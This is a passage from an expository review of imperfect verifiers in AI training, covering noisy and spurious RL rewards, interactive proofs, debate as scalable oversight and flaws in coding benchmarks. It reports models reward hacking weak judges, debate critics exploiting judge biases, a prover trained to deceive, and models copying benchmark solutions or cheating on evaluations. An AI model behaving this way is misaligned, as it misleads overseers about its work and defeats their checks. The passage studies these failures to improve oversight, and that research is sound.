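This has the same form as the formula for the average reward, with t = 1 − η and f = η. The rule with the fewest true errors therefore also has the fewest expected disagreements. The number of examples the learner needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², so 10% noise requires about 1.6 times as many as no noise, and 40% requires 25 times as many.

Even with enough examples, finding the best rule can be hard. In 1993 Michael Kearns identified a large group of problems where it is easy. He considered learners that never look at single examples and only make *statistical queries*, which are requests for averages, such as the share of spam that contains the word "prize". The answers are approximate. Random noise distorts such averages predictably, so one can correct for it. Any rule that is easy to learn from statistical queries is therefore also easy to learn from noisy labels.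 Reinforcement learning also averages over many answers, which helps explain why it copes with random errors.

*Learning parity with noise* is the standard example of a problem that random errors seem to make hard. Someone secretly chooses positions in a string of n bits. Each training example is a random n-bit string, labelled with whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even. If every label is correct, each training example gives one linear equation about the secret, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly.

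But elimination works by adding equations together, and that adds up their errors. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of 20 labels is correct with probability

> 1/2 + (0.8)²⁰/2,

or about 50.6%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The best known algorithms take nearly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power n/log n up to a constant in the exponent, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no fast one exists.

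Checking a proposed secret is still easy. The right one matches about 90% of new labels and any wrong one about 50%, so a hundred examples are nearly always enough to tell them apart. In this case, noise appears to make the secret hard to find, when it would otherwise be easy.

Statistical queries don't help with parity, even without noise. Any two different secrets give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so averages are almost useless for identifying the right one.

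Deliberate errors are worse than random ones. Kearns and Ming Li studied an adversary who can replace a share β of the examples with anything. They showed that if β is ε/(1 + ε) or more, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε, however many examples it has, because the adversary can add examples that make a right rule and a wrong rule fit the data equally well. A learner can guarantee an error rate below 5% only if the adversary controls less than 4.8% of the data.

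Most faults in unit tests and model judges are accidental, but reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that happens to exploit them. The effects of random noise therefore don't reliably predict how much damage persistent errors can do.

### Rewards that carry no information

A checker that tosses a coin has t = f, so by the formula, training on its verdicts should not improve a model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. In the paper's first version, rewarding answers only for their format added 13.8 points, and rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label added 24.1. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

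*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to *clipping*, a limit on how far each update may change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but a word with probability 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Random increases and decreases then don't cancel out, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. This model often writes Python code while reasoning about maths, and Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90%. Unlike the models in the arithmetic experiments, this one was more likely to answer correctly when it wrote code.

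A simpler explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying layers inside the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

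The explanation is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping with random rewards mostly makes a model's answers less varied, and does not convey useful information. It also reports that its training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. Gupta and Joshi list the strength of the starting model as a third explanation and consider the question open.

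The experiment with incorrect labels used model answers that the original checker had marked wrong as the answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that many of these answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the labels and repeated the training. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with correct labels, and no better than with a reward for format alone.

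When a problem's answer key is wrong, the error is persistent. The checker rejects every correct answer to that problem and accepts one particular wrong one, so t is 0 and f is above 0. Cai and colleagues' forward correction assumes the same error rates for every problem, and it did not help in Zhu and Kang's tests. Wrong keys can be common. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 372 of them. Training on the uncorrected examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy.

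Results that seem to contradict this often involve a different kind of error. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted for a random 40% of the problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The random inversion didn't favor the model's usual mistakes, whereas Zhu and Kang's labels came from those mistakes. Random inversion can still be harmful, though, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the problems had inverted rewards.

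### Models that check their own answers

A model can also act as its own checker. The *generation–verification gap* is how much its accuracy rises when it filters or reweights its answers by its own judgement. For simple filtering, Bayes' rule gives

> gap = r(1 − r)(t − f) / s,

where s = rt + (1 − r)f is the share of answers the model accepts. For example, if 60% of its answers are correct and it accepts 80% of those and half of the wrong ones, filtering raises its accuracy from 60% to about 71%. The gap is positive only if t is above f, so a model that finds its mistakes as convincing as its correct answers gains nothing.

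*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Yuda Song and colleagues, measured this for many models that are now old. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the result depended heavily on how the model checked itself. When Qwen-1.5 models chose between "correct" and "incorrect", a relative version of the gap was 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model but −6.1% for the 14-billion one. When they reasoned first and then gave a score, every model except the smallest had a positive gap, but no gap exceeded 2.5%.

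A common way to train a model repeatedly on filtered answers, rather than filter them just once, is to treat the model's most frequent answer to each problem as correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the majority answer is wrong, most wrong answers differ from it, so the checker is right to reject them.

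Despite the 92%, whenever the majority answer is wrong, every accepted answer is wrong, so t is 0 for that problem and training reinforces the mistake. The method still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a small set of competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%, though the model had partly memorised the problems.

Longer training on larger sets of problems has gone badly. In the survey's main study of this, every reward from the model itself eventually led to collapse, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. An average can also hide the damage. In another study, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%, but their first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

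When the majority answer also had to have a Lean proof, training worked about as well as it did with the true answers. One model averaged 35.40% with the proof requirement and 35.56% with the true answers. Correct labels for a fifth of the problems also prevented collapse, but only if the researchers chose those problems carefully.

### Learning a checker from examples

An outside checker for written reasoning often has to be learned from examples too. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), by Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues, studies how many examples this takes. In the simplest setting, the learner sees random pieces of reasoning, each labelled as correct or with its first faulty step, and has to choose from a known set of N checkers, one of which is always right.

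Choosing any checker that agrees with all m examples works if m is large enough. A checker that errs on more than a share ε of such reasoning agrees with all the examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep the chance of choosing any such checker below δ, it is therefore enough to have

> m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible checkers, about 70,000 examples give an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence.

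This guarantee covers only reasoning from the same source as the examples. A model that trains against the checker, or searches for arguments it accepts, can concentrate on the remaining 1%. Balcan and colleagues therefore also define *trustable* verifiers, which must never accept faulty reasoning, wherever it comes from, and must accept trusted correct solutions to most problems. The learner gets random problems, each with a few trusted correct solutions. The guarantee for trustable verifiers requires a finite set of possible reasoning steps.

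In a simple case, there are K possible rules of inference, each always valid or always invalid, and the learner allows only rules it has seen in trusted solutions. It then never accepts an invalid step, even from an adversary who knows exactly how it works, but it may reject a correct solution that uses a rule it hasn't seen.

After m random solutions, the probability that a new one contains an unseen rule is at most K/(m + 1), because each of the K rules can be unique to at most one of the m + 1 solutions. With 1,000 rules, 100,000 solutions are enough to reduce such rejections to 1%. For other sets of possible checkers, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to N instead of log N.

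This kind of soundness depends on flawless examples. If even one trusted solution contains an invalid rule, the learner will allow that rule from then on, and an adversary can exploit it.

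## Letting the solver help the checker: interactive proofs and debate

A checker can verify far more if it can question the solver, even one it doesn't trust. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized this as the *interactive proof*, in which a polynomial-time verifier exchanges messages with a *prover* that has unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

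The verifier has to use randomness. Otherwise the prover could predict every question and hand over the whole conversation in advance as a witness, so the verifier could check nothing beyond NP.

### One round of the sum-check protocol

Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula probably isn't in NP, but the *sum-check protocol* lets a weak verifier check a count anyway. Four of the eight possible assignments satisfy this formula:

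> (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z)

To turn it into a polynomial, write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace ¬a with 1 − a and a ∨ b with a + b − ab, and multiply the clauses:

> g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz)

The value of g is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so adding g over all eight assignments counts the satisfying ones. The arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

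The prover claims that the total is 4. The verifier asks for the sum over y and z only, as a polynomial in x, and an honest prover sends 2x + 1. The values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4 as claimed. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. The prover now has to show that g(5, y, z), summed over y and z, equals 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. This is the same kind of claim with one fewer variable. After two more rounds no variables are left, and the verifier calculates a single value of g itself.

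Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 5. It would have to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false polynomial matches the true one for at most one of the 101 choices of x. At x = 5 it gives 16 instead of 11, so the prover starts the next round with another false claim to defend. The verifier also has to reject any polynomial whose degree is too high, because it could match the true one at many points.

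If a prover lies about the sum of a polynomial of degree d in n variables, modulo a prime q, the verifier accepts the lie with probability at most nd/q, according to *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024). A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses gives a polynomial of degree at most 1,290, and q must exceed 2¹⁰⁰ so that the count of satisfying assignments can't wrap around. The verifier then accepts a false count with probability at most about 10⁻²⁵. It needs only 100 short rounds, while a prover that adds up every term must add about 10³⁰ terms.

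### What questioning makes checkable

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented the protocol to check counts. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) recounts that the protocol soon led to Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE. The theorem means that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include whether a formula is unsatisfiable, whether a delivery tour is the shortest, and who wins a game of generalised chess with a cap on its length. The claim being checked has to be exact, though, because the protocol needs a polynomial to work on.

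The *PCP theorem* of 1992 (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that a witness for any claim in NP can be rewritten so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The verifier accepts every correct proof. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects at least half the time, whatever text it receives, so a few repetitions make a wrong acceptance very unlikely, as with Freivalds' test.

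Spot checks of an ordinary proof can easily miss a mistake. If one line in 10,000 is wrong, reading three random lines finds it 0.03% of the time. The rewritten proof again uses polynomials, this time to spread any mistake over much of the text. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so lists of their values at 1,000 points differ in at least 99% of places. The prover has to commit to the text before the verifier chooses where to read.

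*A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out that Shamir's theorem allows the prover exponential time even when the problem is easy. This makes the theorem unhelpful to someone who rents a large computer and wants to check its results. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol for this *delegation of computation*. They treat the computation as a circuit with a regular structure, arranged in layers. Sum-check reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer below, until the only claim left is about the inputs, which the verifier can check directly. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. The verifier's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input plus the number of layers, so the verifier saves the most work on computations with many parallel steps.

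A checker can use the program it is checking as its prover. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced this method, called *program checking*, in 1989. Their checker may run the program on any inputs it chooses. It must accept if the program is right on every input, and it must reject with high probability if the answer being tested is wrong.

For example, suppose a program reports that two networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they don't, the shuffled copy gives no information about which network the checker picked, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. Twenty rounds expose almost any wrong answer of this kind.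 The test works even if the program's errors are persistent, because the checker's own choice determines what each answer should be.

### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems. Two systems take turns arguing for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

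Chess illustrates the connection with PSPACE. A written strategy for winning is far too long for a judge to check, but if two perfect players play the position out, the judge only has to follow one sequence of moves and recognise checkmate. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, provided the debaters play optimally and the judge can correctly assess the end of the debate. Under those conditions, the debater with the true answer can always win, though optimal play may take the debaters exponential time.

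The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called *cross-examination*. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's value for that gate and her values for its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits. With a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits, though Alice still has to write out a billion values and Bob has to find any mistake. The paper also proves that a judge can decide any problem that polynomial-length debates before efficient judges can decide, while reading a number of bits that grows only like log n, where n is the length of the input.

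### Obfuscated arguments

Bob's task can be too hard even when he knows that Alice is wrong. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and improved the rules as problems came up. *Debate update* (2020) describes one problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two large primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor of N. She can do this without knowing which of these subclaims is false. A quick test tells Bob that N isn't prime, so he knows that one of them is. But a *recursive debate* continues on whichever subclaim is in dispute, so Bob has to name the false one, and tracking the divisor down through ever smaller ranges amounts to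 factoring N. If he guesses, he will probably choose a true subclaim and lose.

The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be a flaw somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say that about a sound argument, and then no long argument would win.

Two later protocols try to limit the work an honest debater has to do. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *doubly-efficient debate*. It starts from a long computation that people could in principle follow, in which some steps are requests for human judgement. Alice carries out the computation, Bob disputes a step, and the judge checks only a small part of it. The honest debater's work is polynomial in the length of the computation, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing by doing exponentially more work. The human answers may vary at random, as long as the result isn't too sensitive to their probabilities.

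This guarantee assumes that an AI system can write out the whole computation in steps people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing it out this way can take far too many steps, even when a version that only an AI could judge is short. The debaters then have to split the problem into subproblems and explore only one path, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

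*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a way around this. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until it reaches one simple enough for a human to judge.

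In the example with N, Bob can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor, so the expected number of false subclaims is one. To win, Alice would have to show that one of these figures is clearly wrong, but she knows no more than Bob about where the divisor lies.

According to the summary in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the honest side can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent if the argument is *stable*. Roughly, this means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can defeat any incorrect argument even without stability, so soundness doesn't depend on it. Completeness does, so a true claim may lose if its only arguments are unstable, and a supervisor would have to do without some correct answers.

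### Judges who repeat their mistakes

Each of these protocols ends with a judgement about something small, and the theorems assume that any errors in this judgement are random. Repetition corrects random errors, but persistent errors do much more damage because the debaters choose what the judge looks at.

Suppose a judge always accepts one kind of false step, which makes up one in a thousand steps in ordinary arguments. On a random sample, this judge would look 99.9% accurate. But a dishonest Alice can build her whole argument around such a step. Bob correctly points to it, the judge accepts the step anyway, and Alice wins. Cross-examination makes this worse in one respect, because the result depends on only a few bits.

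*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) listed biased judges as an open problem for the theory. Irving describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a much larger computation, in which people would answer every question along every branch. If those people are all biased in the same direction, the full computation may give a bad answer, and a perfect debate protocol would give the same bad answer faster.

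The problem matters for attempts to show that a particular AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest during deployment, and its users can tolerate some errors. Persistent errors in the judge undermine the second claim, because the system can then win without being honest.

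*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers a partial remedy. It assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human answers to up to a share ε of all questions with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size.

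With ε = 1%, Bob can defeat an argument that depends on a single human answer by changing that answer. But he can change only about ten of the answers to 1,000 randomly sampled questions, so an argument that relies on the majority answer can still hold.

The rule has to specify which questions the 1% covers, and neither obvious choice is satisfactory. One choice is the questions people normally face. But trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that almost never come up in ordinary life, and people could be wrong about nearly all of those while still being right 99% of the time overall. The other choice is the questions that arise in debates. Anyone can observe those, but people's error rate on them is another assumption.

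In the discussion below the post, a commenter objects that Bob may have too much power. The questions relevant to any one topic are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could mark them all and leave Alice able to prove very little. The reply suggests raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then reducing it slightly. This finds roughly the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but it doesn't establish that human errors stay below that level. It is also unclear whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

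Another difficulty is that many subclaims can share a source of error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose five subclaims rely on the same experiment and each looks 90% likely. A judge who treats them as independent would think it almost impossible for all five to be false, but a flaw in the experiment could make them all false.

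### Early experiments with weak judges

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, which two debaters took turns choosing. With six pixels, its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were picked at random.

Later experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debate raised accuracy in such experiments from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Much of this improvement may come from the debaters quoting the hidden text, so it is weak evidence of how well a judge can check reasoning.

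*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including maths, programming and logic. Strong models debated, with weaker models as judges. Debate did better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. But on tasks where the judge could see all the relevant information, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

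They also examined 12 debates on logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. The theory assumes that a judge will recognise a false step once someone has isolated it, and that assumption failed in these debates.

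A *prover–verifier game* trains the judge as well. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school maths problems. They also trained a larger model to play two roles, a "helpful" prover that writes correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover that writes wrong ones, both aiming to have the verifier accept them. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's accuracy rose. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people with limited time to check, but the sneaky prover's became harder, so the same training also produced a model that is good at deceiving people.

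### How far a weak judge can reach

In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between a supervisor and the system it supervises. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess and studied four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding backdoors in code, and a simulated conflict called Wargames. They used the results to estimate how often a chain of supervisors, each overseeing the next stronger one, would succeed. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would ordinarily win about ten times out of eleven, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for Wargames. The estimates fell further as the supervised system became stronger.

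The gap between judge and debater isn't the only one that matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose an answer, a critic (another copy of the same model) agree or disagree, and a weaker model give the verdict. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones:

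| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are easy to test before relying on a debate.

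In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and left wrong rejections about the same. When correct answers are rare, reducing false acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

### Training with a debate judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge rewarded any solution it accepted as correct. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and in that role it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

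In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the accuracy of the solutions eventually fell. Debate kept the judge's accuracy stable for much longer. With debate, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with the true answers. It also stayed near its peak, which matters because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

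Every reward, including the baseline's, was the average of eight independent verdicts by the judge. Averaging would have removed most random errors, so the baseline must have learned to exploit persistent ones. A critic can counter persistent errors by giving the judge new information about the answer, which an extra verdict doesn't do.

But the critic can exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured long texts. A 150-word limit prevented this, but it also restricted what an honest critic could explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

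### Human judges, rhetoric and prior beliefs

People can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding, flawed logic or heavy emphasis on its first claims. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

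The experiment used only four stories, and none of the styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of typical rhetoric. Training against a judge would select for persuasive rhetoric in much the same way, but over a far longer period.

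Debate can still correct mistaken beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the participants started with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, though random guessing would have scored 50%. Consultancy made no significant difference.

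Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges, raising GPT-5.2's from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowering that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a true or a false belief about the subject, which comes close to a direct test of persistent error. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, when its belief was true, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when its belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, so it was still wrong about four times out of five.

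Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and suggested using diverse juries. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The panel's make-up mattered more. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the seven judges used a mix of models and personas, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

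## Tests, model judges and human reviewers: measured errors

A checker's wrong rejections are easier to find than its wrong acceptances, because people have a reason to complain when it rejects their correct answers, but few complain when it accepts a wrong one. Its measured error rate therefore depends heavily on which verdicts the auditors chose to re-examine.

### Tests that reject correct programs

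The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are real issues from open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a *patch*. Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue and leaves everything else working. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

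They missed enough flaws that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description never mentioned. For one problem they imported a function by name, so a correct patch failed if it called the function anything else.
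- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single issue, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. The auditors picked problems that a good model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates for the full set. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass, since problems with such tests would rarely be among those a model fails.

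These errors are persistent. A model can pass a test that requires a particular function name only by guessing or remembering the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. So near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly measure memory.

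### A replacement with flaws of both kinds

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

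An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then examined those tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag did not receive the same scrutiny.

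Many of the flaws were again overly strict tests or missing requirements, but this audit also counted low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be incomplete fixes, and others may be copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If a copied fix is correct, better tests would not catch it, but it would still be a mistake to treat the pass as evidence that the model can solve the problem.

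### Patches that pass but nobody would merge

Tests check only what a program does. A *maintainer*, who decides which patches go into a project, also cares whether other people can read the code and build on it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two standards twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects. Its patches passed the tests from the original human fixes 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and considered none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems, but only one failed at its main job. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took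 for the whole issue.

Three of those four verdicts were therefore right if "correct" means that the program works, but all four were wrong if it means that the patch is ready to use. Anyone who quotes a false acceptance rate for a test suite should say which meaning they are using. The projects in this study were also unusually demanding, as large, mature projects tend to be.

In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

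Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, while maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 31% after the adjustment. If no patch worth merging failed the tests, the tests accepted between 36% and 44% of the unmergeable patches. Poor style explains only some of the rejections. Many of the rejected patches had not fixed the underlying problem, according to The Decoder.

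To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have merged a failed patch for only one of those issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two measured different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject a correct patch, while METR asked how many of the rejected patches were good. Most rejected patches are wrong, so that number can be low even if the tests would reject some correct patches. With only 27 issues, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

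The 68% figure shows how much human verdicts vary, but the reason is unclear because the study had only one review per patch. A maintainer may have been careless that day, in which case a second look would help, or may always apply stricter standards than the colleague who merged the original. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they mostly disagreed about finishing touches.

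METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after feedback.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there are over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

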